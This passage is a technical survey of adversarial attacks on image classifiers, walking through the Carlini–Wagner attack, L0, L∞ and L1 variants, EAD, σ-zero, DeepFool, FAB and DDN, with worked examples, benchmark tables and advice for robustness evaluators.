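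### Rounding to 256 levels

An ordinary image file stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but the attack works with real numbers. An image that fools the network may therefore no longer fool it after its pixel values are converted to integers. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) calls this the discretisation problem.

One level is 1/255, or about 0.0039, so rounding removes any change smaller than 0.00196. The L2 distance that rounding can remove grows with the number of coordinates. If every coordinate changes by just under half a level, rounding restores the original image exactly, even though the L2 distance is about 0.055 for an MNIST image, 0.11 for a CIFAR-10 image (a 32-by-32 colour picture from one of ten classes), and 1.02 for a 299-by-299 colour photograph. Real perturbations are less even, so some of their changes remain after rounding.

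Zhang and colleagues calculated how rounding changes a step in a random direction. In a 299-by-299 colour image, rounding removes nearly all of a step shorter than 0.1, so an attack that rounds after every step wastes that iteration. Rounding makes large steps slightly longer because it adds an error of about 0.59. The new length is the square root of the sum of the squares of the original length and this error, so a step of length 3 becomes about 3.06.

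Their measurements show the same dependence on image size. With 100 gradient steps, rounding raised the average distance for Carlini and Wagner's attack on ImageNet from 1.37 to 1.70. The share of images with a successful perturbation at a distance of 1 or less fell from 23% to zero. On MNIST the average barely changed, from 1.93 to 1.94.

It also matters when the attack rounds. For Zhang and colleagues' own attack on ImageNet, the average distance was 1.43 with rounding only at the end, 0.32 with rounding at every iteration, and 0.28 with each step adjusted to allow for rounding. The average without rounding was 0.16, and rounding can add at most 1.02 to a distance, so rounding alone can't explain the 1.43. Perhaps the closest images failed after rounding, which left only earlier, more distant ones.

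Carlini and Wagner round once, at the end. If the rounded image loses its target label, they repair it with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time, and they report that this search never failed. Their success rates include the rounding step. For example, suppose the original class leads the target by 8. Raising the first pixel by one level lowers this lead by 3, and lowering the second pixel by one level lowers it by 1.5. The shortest real-valued change that removes this lead is +2.13 and −1.07, with a length of 2.39 levels. Rounding gives +2 and −1, which leaves a lead of 0.5. Lowering the second pixel by one more level gives +2 and −2, which succeeds with a length of 2.83 levels.

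Other methods choose the rounding direction to suit the attack. *DMS* (2024) uses the gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down. In the example, rounding both values in the direction that helps the attack gives +3 and −2, which also succeeds but has a length of 3.61. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) treats rounding as a search over a few integers near each value. Even with only two options per pixel, an image of n pixels has 2ⁿ possible roundings.

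### The confidence parameter κ

The complete attack adds a confidence parameter, κ, to the hinge:

f(x′) = max(max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)_t, −κ)

With κ = 0, this is f6. With κ = 5, f keeps falling until the target class leads by 5. The untargeted form replaces the difference with the margin of the correct class.

A positive κ makes the perturbation larger. In the one-dimensional example with a margin of 2 − 4δ, the label changes at δ = 0.5, but κ = 1 requires δ = 0.75. Carlini and Wagner therefore set κ = 0 when they look for the smallest perturbation, and use larger values to test whether adversarial examples also fool another network.

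### The algorithm step by step

The steps below follow the paper and, for the numerical settings, Carlini's code.

1. Choose a target class t. Shrink the image very slightly towards mid-grey and convert every pixel to w with arctanh. Set c = 0.001.
2. Reset Adam and return w to its starting value. Run 10,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 to minimise ‖(tanh(w) + 1)/2 − x‖₂² + c·f((tanh(w) + 1)/2).
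3. After every step, check whether the network labels the image t with a lead of at least κ. If it does, and the image is closer to the original than any earlier success, save it.
4. Update c by binary search, counting a value as successful if any of its 10,000 steps succeeded. Until one value succeeds, multiply c by 10 each time.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for nine values of c in total. If the user asks for ten or more, the code uses the last run to repeat the smallest value that worked.
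6. Restart from random points. If r is the distance of the closest adversarial example so far, draw points uniformly from the ball of radius r around the original and run gradient descent from each.
7. Round the saved image to 256 levels, check its label, and repair it if necessary. Return the closest valid image, or report a failure.

If the search first succeeds at c = 1, that is the fourth value tried, and the remaining five narrow the interval between 0.1 and 1 to a width of about 0.03. The random restarts reduce the risk that gradient descent ends in a poor local minimum, though the paper does not give the number of restarts. *l2_attack.py* includes neither the restarts nor the rounding, so anyone using that file has to add steps 6 and 7.

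Step 3 is needed because the last image is often not the best one. Zhang and colleagues explain that once the target has the required lead, f stops changing and the distance term pulls the image back towards the original. The image then moves back and forth across the boundary, and the last step may leave it on the wrong side.

### What to log, and common faults

A useful log records the following for each image:

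- During the gradient steps, the distance, f, the current label and the size of the gradient, at regular intervals.
- For each value of c, whether the attack succeeded, the closest distance, and the step that produced it.
- For each restart, the starting distance and the closest distance it reached.
- After rounding, the label and distance again, with the number of pixels that the repair changed.

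If the smallest distance is still falling at the end of a run, the attack needs more steps. If f stays the same for every c, the gradient has probably vanished, and the attack's failure is weak evidence that the network is robust. Carlini (2016) notes in *nn robust attacks* that each setting trades strength against speed. An evaluator can therefore repeat the attack on a few images with stronger settings and see whether the distances shrink.

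Several faults can weaken the attack or distort its results:

- The model returns probabilities instead of logits. Carlini's code requires a model without its softmax layer. With the softmax, f6 becomes f2, which failed on more than half the random targets.
- The pixels are on the wrong scale. *l2_attack.py* expects values from −0.5 to 0.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, arctanh is undefined for almost every pixel brighter than mid-grey.
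- A random starting point lies outside the box, so it has no corresponding w. The attack must clip it first.
- Adam keeps its running averages from the previous c. They belong to a different objective and distort the first steps.
- The evaluator reports squared distances as L2 distances. The variable l2dist in Carlini's code is a sum of squares without the square root.
- The attack stops too early. With early stopping on, Carlini's code checks progress after each tenth of the run. In a run of 100 steps, a purely black-and-white image will hardly have changed by the first check.
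- The default settings are weak. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner* tries five values of c with 1,000 steps each. This is 5,000 steps in total, against 90,000 in Carlini's file.

### Results against DeepFool

Carlini and Wagner compared the attack with their own implementation of DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest boundary. DeepFool is untargeted, so the fair comparison is with the attack's results on the easiest target class. Rony and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2018 with untargeted attacks, using their own port of Carlini and Wagner's code and the version of DeepFool in the attack library Foolbox. The table gives average L2 distances over successful attacks.

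| Dataset | C&W, 2016 | DeepFool, 2016 | C&W, 2018 | DeepFool, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 2.11 | 1.40 | 1.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.154 | 0.180 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.469 | 0.380 |

In the 2016 experiments both attacks always succeeded, and Carlini and Wagner's perturbations were shorter by factors of about 1.6 on MNIST, 5 on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 on ImageNet. They claim an improvement of 2 to 10 times for L0 and L2 distance, but the MNIST result falls short. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks were small, with four convolutional layers each, and the ImageNet network, Inception v3, is now old. The CIFAR-10 network was only 80% accurate, when the best networks of the time reached 95%. Carlini and Wagner note that a misclassified image needs no change in the easiest-target case, so the CIFAR-10 average may include many zeros.

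The large gaps between DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet did not recur in 2018. On CIFAR-10, with the same architecture, the perturbations from Foolbox's DeepFool were only 17% larger than those from Carlini and Wagner's attack. On ImageNet they were about 19% smaller, though DeepFool failed on 1.5% of the images. Much of the fivefold gap on CIFAR-10 therefore probably came from the 2016 implementation of DeepFool. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's attack kept a clear advantage, and DeepFool succeeded on only 75.4% of the images.

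## Attacks that change few pixels, or every pixel very little

The L2 attack can use gradient descent directly because squared L2 distance has a useful slope for every changed pixel. The other three distances each need a different method. The L0 count stays the same when an already changed pixel is changed further, so its gradient gives no direction. L∞ distance depends only on the largest change. L1 distance has a kink at zero, where most coordinates of a sparse perturbation should end up.

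### L0: freezing the least useful pixels

For L0 distance, Carlini and Wagner run the L2 attack repeatedly to find out which pixels the perturbation can do without:

1. Allow changes to every pixel and run the L2 attack to get an adversarial example x + δ.
2. Compute the gradient of f, the misclassification term, at x + δ. Multiply it by δ, pixel by pixel, to estimate how much each change lowers f.
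3. Return the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value and freeze it there.
4. Run the L2 attack on the remaining pixels, starting from the previous solution. Go back to step 2 until the L2 attack fails, then keep the last success.

In each round, c starts at about 0.0001 and doubles until the L2 attack succeeds or c passes a limit such as 10¹⁰. Starting each round from the previous solution avoids most of the computation, because freezing one more pixel usually changes the solution very little. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attack then takes about as long as a single-start L2 attack, but it is much slower on ImageNet.

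The printed rule in step 2 freezes the pixel with the minimum gᵢ·δᵢ, but this product is negative for a useful change, so the rule would freeze the most useful pixel. The explanation beside it makes clear that the rule should freeze the pixel whose change reduces f the least. Also, with κ = 0 the hinge is flat once the target class leads, so its gradient is zero at most adversarial examples. The scores therefore need the gradient of the logit difference without the hinge.

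The attack ends with a set from which it can remove no more pixels, but a smaller set may exist. Suppose the original class leads the target by 2, and each of three pixels lowers this lead at a constant rate as it brightens.

| Pixel | Rate | Room to brighten | Change in first L2 solution | Contribution | Change after freezing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
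| C | 4 | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.25 |

The attack freezes A because A contributes least. It then can't freeze B or C, since changing either one alone lowers the lead by at most 1.2, so it returns a solution that changes both. But brightening A alone by 1.0 would have been enough. The attack misses this because the L2 solution relies on pixels with a large effect per unit of change, while minimising L0 distance requires pixels with a large total effect.

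JSMA, the older greedy saliency-map attack, starts with no changed pixels and adds the most influential ones. It chooses its early pixels using gradients from an image that is still far from the target class. Carlini and Wagner's attack instead removes pixels from the set it may change, so each step starts from a working adversarial example and can readjust all the remaining pixels. The table gives the average number of changed pixels on undefended networks.

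| Dataset and target class | C&W L0 | JSMA with logits | JSMA with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest | 8.5 | 20 | 17 |
| MNIST, random | 16 | 56 | 45 |
| MNIST, hardest | 33 | 180 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 13 | 58 | 110 |

All these attacks succeeded on every image, except JSMA with logits, which had a success rate of only 98% for the hardest MNIST targets. The comparison is cleaner on MNIST because its images are greyscale, and JSMA counts each colour channel separately. Choosing which pixel to freeze by the size of its change alone, without the gradient, made L0 distances 1.5 times as large.

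On ImageNet, the C&W L0 attack changed an average of 410 pixels, less than 0.5% of the image, when the target class was random, and 5,200 when it was the least likely class. JSMA could not run on ImageNet because its search over pairs of pixels would need about 2³⁶ operations per step. Although the L0 attack changes few pixels, Carlini and Wagner describe its MNIST examples as visually noticeable.

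### L∞: penalising every large change at once

The obvious objective for L∞ distance is c·f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖∞. Its distance term has a gradient only for the largest change, so gradient descent oscillates. Suppose two coordinates have changes of 0.50 and 0.49. At each step, f raises both by 0.01 and the distance term lowers the larger one by 0.02. The changes become 0.49 and 0.50, then 0.50 and 0.49 again, and the maximum never falls. The problem is worse with hundreds of coordinates near the maximum, because each step lowers only one of them while f can raise all the others.

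Carlini and Wagner replace the distance with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ:

minimise c·f(x + δ) + Σᵢ (|δᵢ| − τ)⁺

The printed formula omits the absolute value, but the attack could then darken pixels without being penalized. In the example, with τ = 0.45, the penalty reduces both changes by 0.01 at each step until they reach the threshold.

The threshold τ starts at 1. If every change in a solution is below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that solution. Otherwise it stops. The constant c starts low and doubles as in the L0 attack. Reaching a distance of 0.16 takes 18 reductions of τ, and reaching 0.013 takes 42. The factor of 0.9 also limits precision. If the attack succeeds at one threshold and fails at the next, the smallest distance it could have reached may be up to 10% below the last successful threshold.

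The main competing attack was iterative gradient sign, an early form of projected gradient descent for L∞ distance. Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest budget ε at which it succeeded. The table gives average L∞ distances over successful attacks.

| Dataset and target class | C&W L∞ | Iterative gradient sign |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| MNIST, random | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| MNIST, hardest | 0.23 | 0.26 |
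| CIFAR-10, easiest | 0.0092 | 0.0078 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest | 0.019 | 0.023 |
| ImageNet, random | 0.006 | 0.01 |

The gains on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are small, and for the easiest CIFAR-10 targets the C&W distance is 18% larger. The CIFAR-10 result contradicts the paper's claim that its attacks find closer examples for each distance on all three datasets. The coarse reduction of τ may explain part of the shortfall. The new attack was also about ten times slower than iterative gradient sign.

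Its advantage is clearer on ImageNet, where it always succeeded. Iterative gradient sign failed on 1% of random targets and needed larger changes. Carlini and Wagner claim that they can give an ImageNet photograph any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. Flipping that bit changes a pixel by one grey level, or about 0.004, which matches their average for untargeted attacks. But their averages were 0.006 for random targets and 0.01 for the least likely class, so many targets needed larger changes.

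### L1: the elastic-net attack

L1 distance is the same whether one coordinate changes by 0.5 or fifty change by 0.01 each. Minimising it still favours sparse perturbations, because shrinking a small change reduces the distance by as much per unit as shrinking a large one. With squared L2 distance, the reduction per unit gets smaller as the change does, so small changes tend to remain.

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, add an L1 term to the C&W objective:

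minimise c·f(x) + β‖x − x₀‖₁ + ‖x − x₀‖₂² subject to x ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here x₀ is the original image. With β = 0, this is the C&W L2 problem. Statisticians call the sum of an L1 and a squared L2 penalty an elastic net, and use it to select a few relevant variables from many.

Plain gradient descent handles the L1 term badly. Its slope jumps from −β to β at zero, so a coordinate that should return to its original value keeps stepping over it. EAD therefore takes a gradient step on the other two terms and then applies a shrinkage-thresholding rule to the result z. A coordinate within β of its original value goes back to that value exactly. Any other coordinate moves towards its original value by β, and the attack then clips it to the valid range. With β = 0.05, one step might look like this:

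| Original value | After gradient step | Change | After shrinkage | Remaining change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.46 | −0.04 |
| 0.90 | 1.08 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The L1 distance falls from 0.42 to 0.21, and one coordinate of the perturbation becomes zero. The implementation adds momentum by taking the next gradient at a point slightly beyond the latest image. It returns the successful image with the smallest elastic-net penalty or, under a second rule, the smallest L1 distance.

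The standard form of this algorithm sets the threshold to β times the step size, but EAD uses β itself. At EAD's initial step size of 0.01, the L1 term therefore has 100 times the weight stated in the objective, and this factor grows as the step size falls.

Chen and colleagues report that the tanh change of variable is ineffective with an L1 term, because raising β to 0.01 reduced the L1 distance for the easiest MNIST targets only from 13.93 to 12.98. EAD reached 7.27 with the same β. But β is scaled differently in the two methods. An equivalent weight in EAD is about 0.0001, and its distance there was 12.79. Much of the apparent failure of tanh may therefore come from the difference in scale, although only EAD's shrinkage rule sets changes to exactly zero.

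The next table compares three attacks from the same paper, all with random targets and a 100% success rate. EAD uses β = 0.001 and returns the image with the smallest L1 distance.

| Dataset | Attack | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | C&W L2 | 13.6 | 0.39 | 0.044 |
| CIFAR-10 | EAD | 6.1 | 0.61 | 0.170 |
| CIFAR-10 | Iterative gradient sign | 33.3 | 0.68 | 0.018 |
| ImageNet | C&W L2 | 232 | 0.71 | 0.030 |
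| ImageNet | EAD | 41 | 1.60 | 0.293 |
| ImageNet | Iterative gradient sign | 864 | 2.08 | 0.010 |

Each attack gives the smallest value for the distance it was designed to minimize, but much larger values for the other distances than the attacks designed for them. An evaluator who ran only the L2 attack on ImageNet would overestimate the average L1 distance by a factor of more than five.

### Do L1 attacks need large changes to single coordinates?

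An L1 budget limits the total change but not how an attack distributes it. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) also capped the change to any one coordinate and measured how much of an attack's success remained. They tested three existing L1 attacks: APGD-L1, a projected gradient attack that adapts its step size; SLIDE, which updates only the coordinates with the largest gradients; and the L1 version of FMN, a fast minimum-norm attack.

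After each step, their method projects the perturbation onto the nearest one that satisfies the budget, the cap and the box constraint. It shrinks all the changes by the same amount, as in EAD, then clips them, and adjusts the amount of shrinkage until the total fits the budget. For example, if the changes after a step are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 and the budget is 0.6, the projection without a cap gives 0.6, 0 and 0. With a cap of 0.4, it gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which still uses the whole budget. Clipping the uncapped result afterwards would give 0.4, 0 and 0 and leave a third of the budget unused.

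On a CIFAR-10 network with a cap of 16/255, APGD-L1 succeeded on 92% of images when the projection enforced the cap at every step, but on only 47% when the cap was applied at the end. For FMN, the rates were 92% and 4%. A minimum-norm attack stops close to the decision boundary, so removing even a little of the perturbation can restore the correct label.

Shirian and colleagues then looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of each attack's uncapped success. In all 18 combinations of attack and ordinary network, a cap of 32/255 or lower was enough. The budgets were 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 on ImageNet. At the chosen caps, the largest change fell by a median of 80%, and the effective number of changed coordinates, ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², nearly tripled. Median retained success was 97%, but the selection rule already required at least 95%. The more important result is that such low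 caps were enough, which shows that L1 attacks on ordinary networks often concentrate their changes unnecessarily.

The capped attack's perturbations were smaller overall, and their largest changes were also smaller. On an ImageNet network, with the same limit on total change, the median largest change was 0.016 for the capped attack and 0.457 for the uncapped APGD-L1 attack. Two learned measures of visual difference also fell by 68% and 62% at the selected cap, though the study did not test human viewers.

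Networks trained on adversarial examples gave mixed results. APGD-L1 tolerated a cap of 32/255 against a network trained on L1 attacks, but no cap against two networks trained on L∞ attacks. A plausible reason is that a tight cap makes an L1 attack resemble the small, widespread changes that L∞-trained networks have learned to resist. Against the L∞-trained ImageNet network, SLIDE kept all its success with a cap of 4/255, but this is little evidence about the network because SLIDE succeeded only 6% of the time, compared with 21% for uncapped APGD-L1.

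Adding the cap also revealed failures in the original searches. On an ImageNet vision transformer, APGD-L1 succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so a perfect search would succeed at least as often without it. This gives evaluators an easy check. If a tighter constraint raises the success rate, the looser search is missing adversarial examples.

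L1 distance is also an imperfect guide to sparsity. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) varied p between 1 and 2 and found that measured sparsity peaked near p = 1.3, not at p = 1. But the attack algorithm changed just above p = 1, which strongly affected the measurements there, so the result does not isolate the effect of p.

### σ-zero: a smooth version of the count

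To minimise L0 distance by gradient descent, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth function:

Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

The function maps a change of 0.3 to 0.99, one of 0.03 to 0.47, and one of 0.003 to 0.01. It is steepest near 0.02 and almost flat at 0.3. Minimizing it therefore pushes small changes towards zero but has little effect on large ones, whereas minimizing L1 distance pushes all changes towards zero equally.

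The attack is untargeted. It minimises the hinge on the correct class's margin plus the smooth count divided by the number of coordinates. It needs no search for a penalty constant, because the hinge drops out whenever the image is misclassified and leaves only the count to reduce. Each of its 1,000 iterations has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient and divide it by its largest absolute component.
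2. Take a step of size η, which starts at 1 and gradually decreases, and clip the image to the valid range.
3. Set every change smaller than a threshold τ to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3.
4. If the image is misclassified, save it if it has the fewest changes so far, and raise τ by 0.01·η. Otherwise lower τ by the same amount.

Much of the sparsity comes from the threshold. With the smooth count alone, the attack changed every coordinate by a small amount. At the first step, the threshold removes all coordinates whose gradient is less than 30% of the largest. Later it rises while the attack still succeeds with fewer changes, and falls when the network predicts the correct label again.

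The table gives median L0 distances for five of the 18 networks tested. In these tests, the Brendel and Bethge attack, which follows the decision boundary, starts from an image that is already misclassified.

| Network | σ-zero | Brendel and Bethge | FMN | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 16 | 19 | 29 | 49 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 11 | 16 | 26 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L1 attacks | 32 | 34 | 52 | 800 |
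| ImageNet, ordinary | 5 | 7 | 12 | 460 |
| ImageNet, trained against L∞ attacks | 23 | 31 | 58 | 572 |

σ-zero always needed the fewest changes, although its lead over the Brendel and Bethge attack was sometimes small. It was far faster than that attack on ImageNet, taking about 1 to 6 seconds per image instead of roughly 180 to 230. EAD's results confirm that a small L1 distance can still involve hundreds of changed values.

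These counts are not comparable with Carlini and Wagner's, because σ-zero counts channel values (3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image) while Carlini and Wagner count pixels (1,024). Another difference is that Carlini and Wagner's attacks were targeted.

### Fixed budgets of whole pixels

Which attack looks best can depend on whether the budget counts channel values or whole pixels. With budgets in channel values and 1,000 iterations, Cinà and colleagues report that σ-zero beat several fixed-budget L0 attacks in 17 of 18 configurations. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) instead allowed a fixed number of whole pixels to take any colour and gave each attack 10,000 iterations or queries. On nine robust CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 20 pixels, σ-zero left 19% to 37% of images correctly classified, while sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble of two gradient attacks and a random search,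 left 5% to 14%.

On ImageNet with 50 pixels the gap was smaller, and on one of five networks σ-zero was slightly better than the ensemble. Part of the difference may arise because σ-zero penalizes each changed channel separately, while a pixel budget counts a pixel once even if all three of its channels change. σ-zero is also designed to find the smallest perturbation for each image, not to succeed within 20 pixels.

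The paper also identifies a problem for gradient attacks, which is that a gradient predicts the effect of a small change, but replacing a pixel's colour is a large one. On the nine CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation between the predicted and actual effect of adding a pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28, and on ImageNet it was between −0.21 and 0.04.

The gradient often predicted the effect of undoing a pixel's change better than the effect of changing a new pixel. On four robust ImageNet networks, its ranking of removals had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.65 with their actual effects, compared with 0.06 to 0.12 for additions. The removal score is the gradient times the existing change, which Carlini and Wagner also use to choose which pixel to freeze. These results support their choice to remove pixels, though the removal score also predicted effects poorly on many CIFAR-10 networks.

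The paper's own attack, gradient-guided random search, changes a fixed number of pixels and repeatedly swaps some of them for others. It uses the gradient to propose swaps but keeps a swap only if the loss improves. Without this check, the share of images still classified correctly was 9 to 29 percentage points higher. The full attack was significantly stronger than the ensemble in 8 of 18 main settings, and in 17 it was either stronger or within one point. It also needed less than half the ensemble's maximum computation.

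### Choosing a distance

The choice of distance metric should depend on the changes an attacker could make. L0 suits an attacker who can change a few pixels completely, while L∞ suits one who can change the whole image slightly. L1 and L2 limit the total change but allow some parts of the image to change more than others. A test of a published defence must include the distance for which its designers claim robustness.

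Testing one distance is rarely enough, because the usual budget for one distance allows perturbations that the budget for another forbids. On CIFAR-10, changing every coordinate by the standard L∞ budget of 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.74, more than three times the standard L2 budget of 0.5. An attack within that L2 budget can change a single coordinate by 0.5, about 16 times the L∞ budget.

Robustness to small changes in every pixel also gives little protection against large changes to a few pixels. On five CIFAR-10 networks trained for L∞ robustness, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reduced accuracy to between 3% and 9% by changing 20 of the 1,024 pixels. Two networks trained against sparse attacks kept 35% and 58% accuracy. Scionis and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks do not cover sparse robustness, so a high ranking does not show that a network resists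 sparse attacks.

For each distance, the table lists the reference budgets Scionis and colleagues used and the attack that received most of the computation in their largest ensemble. They built the ensembles automatically from a pool of seven attacks. APGD-min is a minimum-norm version of projected gradient descent with an adaptive step size, and PDGD is primal-dual gradient descent.

| Distance | Budget, CIFAR-10 | Budget, ImageNet | Main attack | Share of queries |
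|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | none given | none given | σ-zero | 71% |
| L1 | 12 | 40 | APGD-min | 75% |
| L2 | 0.5 | 3.0 | PDGD | 51% |
| L∞ | 8/255 | 4/255 | APGD-min | 63% |

An evaluator who can test only one distance should choose the one that matches the threat and limit the conclusion to that distance. For L0, the evaluator must also state whether the figures are counts of pixels or of channel values.

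## Finding small perturbations with fewer gradient steps

In their comparison of loss functions, Carlini and Wagner ran Adam for 10,000 steps with each of 20 values of the penalty constant c, so each attack took 200,000 gradient steps. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. Counting each pass as one query, an attack takes 400,000 queries. To find the easiest and hardest target classes for an MNIST image, they had to attack all nine wrong classes, which took 1.8 million steps per image.

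Carlini and Wagner describe their L2 and L∞ attacks as typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, but decline to give exact timings because they considered an unfair comparison worse than none. Their L2 code ran hundreds of attacks at once on a GPU, which alone made it 10 to 100 times faster, but they had not parallelized their L0 and L∞ code. Among the older attacks, the fast gradient sign code was parallel and the JSMA code was not. Running times would therefore have depended as much on how the code was written as on the algorithms.

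Running time hardly matters to an attacker, because no attack took more than a few minutes per image. It matters more to evaluators who test many images and networks, and to anyone who trains a network on adversarial examples and needs new ones throughout training. Rony and colleagues later timed their port of the L2 attack. With nine values of c and early stopping, it computed about 54,000 gradients per MNIST image, and it took more than 35 hours to attack 1,000 ImageNet photographs on one graphics card.

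### DeepFool: solving the linear problem repeatedly

For a linear classifier the minimum-norm problem has an exact solution, and DeepFool applies that solution to a network. It replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current image, takes the shortest step to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats this until the label changes. For two classes and a score f, the step is

r = −f(x)·∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂²

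DeepFool calculates the length of each step from the score and its gradient, so it needs no penalty constant or learning rate. Its only settings are an iteration limit and the factor of 1.02 by which it multiplies the final perturbation to push it past the boundary.

With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to every other class at each iteration. It divides the gap between the current class's logit and the other class's logit by the length of that gap's gradient. Suppose the current class's logit is 2 above class B's and 1 above class C's, and the gradients of these gaps have lengths 5 and 2. The estimated distances are 0.4 and 0.5, so DeepFool steps towards B, although C has the higher logit.

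Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations. On a 2015 laptop, it took 110 milliseconds per image for a small convolutional network on MNIST, while the L-BFGS attack took more than four seconds and produced perturbations 25% larger. But each DeepFool iteration takes more computation than one backward pass, because the algorithm uses the gradient of every logit.

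DeepFool's perturbations can be much larger than necessary. Suppose an attack changes two pixels by a and b, and the label changes when the score

f = 3 − 4a − 2b − 4b²

falls to zero. At the original image the score is 3 and its gradient is (−4, −2), so DeepFool steps to (0.6, 0.3), at a distance of 0.67. The score there is −0.36, so the label has changed and the search ends. The closest point on the boundary is about (0.32, 0.45), at a distance of only 0.55. DeepFool misses it because the second pixel becomes more effective the more it changes, and the gradient at the original image gives no sign of this. When DeepFool takes several steps, each one starts where the last one ended, and nothing in the algorithm draws the image back towards the original. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy and doesn't guarantee the smallest perturbation.

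The size of the error depends on the network. On the small CIFAR-10 network in the 2018 comparison, DeepFool's perturbations were nearly as small as those of the C&W attack. On an ordinary wide residual network, Rony and colleagues measured an average perturbation size of 0.51 for DeepFool and 0.13 for C&W. With perturbations limited to 0.5, the network classified 38% of images correctly under DeepFool but only 0.2% under C&W. An evaluator who used only DeepFool would have concluded that this undefended network was considerably robust.

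### FAB: pulling the search back to the original

Croce and Hein keep DeepFool's linear approximation but add two ways of staying near the original image. Their fast adaptive boundary attack, FAB, works for L1, L2 and L∞ distance:

1. Approximate the network linearly at the current image and find the nearest boundary with another class.
2. Find the closest points on this approximate boundary to the current image and to the original, keeping both points inside the box.
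3. Move to a weighted average of these two points, or slightly beyond it.
4. If the new image is misclassified, save it if it is the closest so far. Then move it 10% of the way back to the original and start again.

The weight on the original's projection is d/(d + d₀), where d is the current image's distance from the approximate boundary and d₀ is the original's. The attack caps this weight, at 0.1 in one of the paper's tests. The weight is small when the current image is near the boundary, because the approximation is reliable there and may be poor near the original.

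In the two-pixel example, with a maximum weight of 0.1 and no extrapolation, FAB's first iteration gives the same point as DeepFool, at a distance of 0.671. The next three misclassified images are at 0.605, 0.596 and 0.587, and the distance keeps falling towards 0.55. Most of the first improvement comes from moving back towards the original image. Later improvements also depend on the pull, which gradually shifts the perturbation from the first pixel to the second.

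Croce and Hein tested the two additions on an MNIST network trained against L∞ attacks. The pull towards the original improved on DeepFool even without the backward move. The pull also made the attack stronger when the backward move was included and the number of restarts was the same.

After the last iteration, FAB uses three forward passes to look for a closer adversarial example on the straight line to the original. If the new class leads by 0.5 at the adversarial image and trails by 2 at the original, a linear estimate puts the boundary one fifth of the way back to the original. The formula printed in the paper adds these two signed differences instead of subtracting them, which here would move the image away from the original.

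FAB doesn't search over c or use a step size, but the evaluator still sets the number of iterations and restarts, the maximum weight, the backward factor and the extrapolation. Croce and Hein report that their settings carry over well between datasets, networks and distances. Multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change the result, because the constant cancels when FAB divides a logit gap by the length of its gradient.

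Croce and Hein report that FAB does as well as or better than the best earlier attacks. They count two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration, so 100 iterations from one starting point take about 300 passes, while the C&W run on MNIST took more than 100,000. This count treats computing the gradients of all the logits as one backward pass, but standard backpropagation needs a separate pass for each logit. That means about ten per iteration on MNIST and up to a thousand on ImageNet, unless the attack considers only a few classes. FAB can also settle at a local minimum, so it uses restarts, each from a random point half as far from the original input as the best adversarial example so far.

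### DDN: separating direction from length

A penalty attack uses one objective to decide both where to move the image and how far it may go. The decoupled direction and norm attack, DDN, separates these decisions. The gradient chooses the direction, and a simple rule sets the L2 distance according to whether the current image is misclassified. Rony and colleagues repeat the following steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy, rescale it to the current step size, and add it to the perturbation.
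2. If the current image is misclassified, reduce the permitted radius by 5%. Otherwise increase it by 5%.
3. Rescale the perturbation so that its length equals the radius.
4. Clip the image to the valid range and round it to 256 levels.

The attack returns the closest misclassified image it finds during the run. The radius starts at 1, and the step size falls from 1 to 0.01. For a targeted attack, the gradient step lowers the loss for the target class instead of raising the loss for the correct class.

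If the radius shrinks by 5% after each success and grows by 5% after each failure, halving it takes 14 successes in a row, since 0.95¹⁴ is about 0.49. Suppose the perturbation already points in the best direction and the true minimum radius is 0.5. Starting from 1, the attack succeeds at every radius it tries down to 0.513, then fails at 0.488. After that it alternates between success and failure. Each pair of steps multiplies the radius by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the successful radius falls by 0.25% per pair and takes 18 more steps to go from 0.512 to 0.501.

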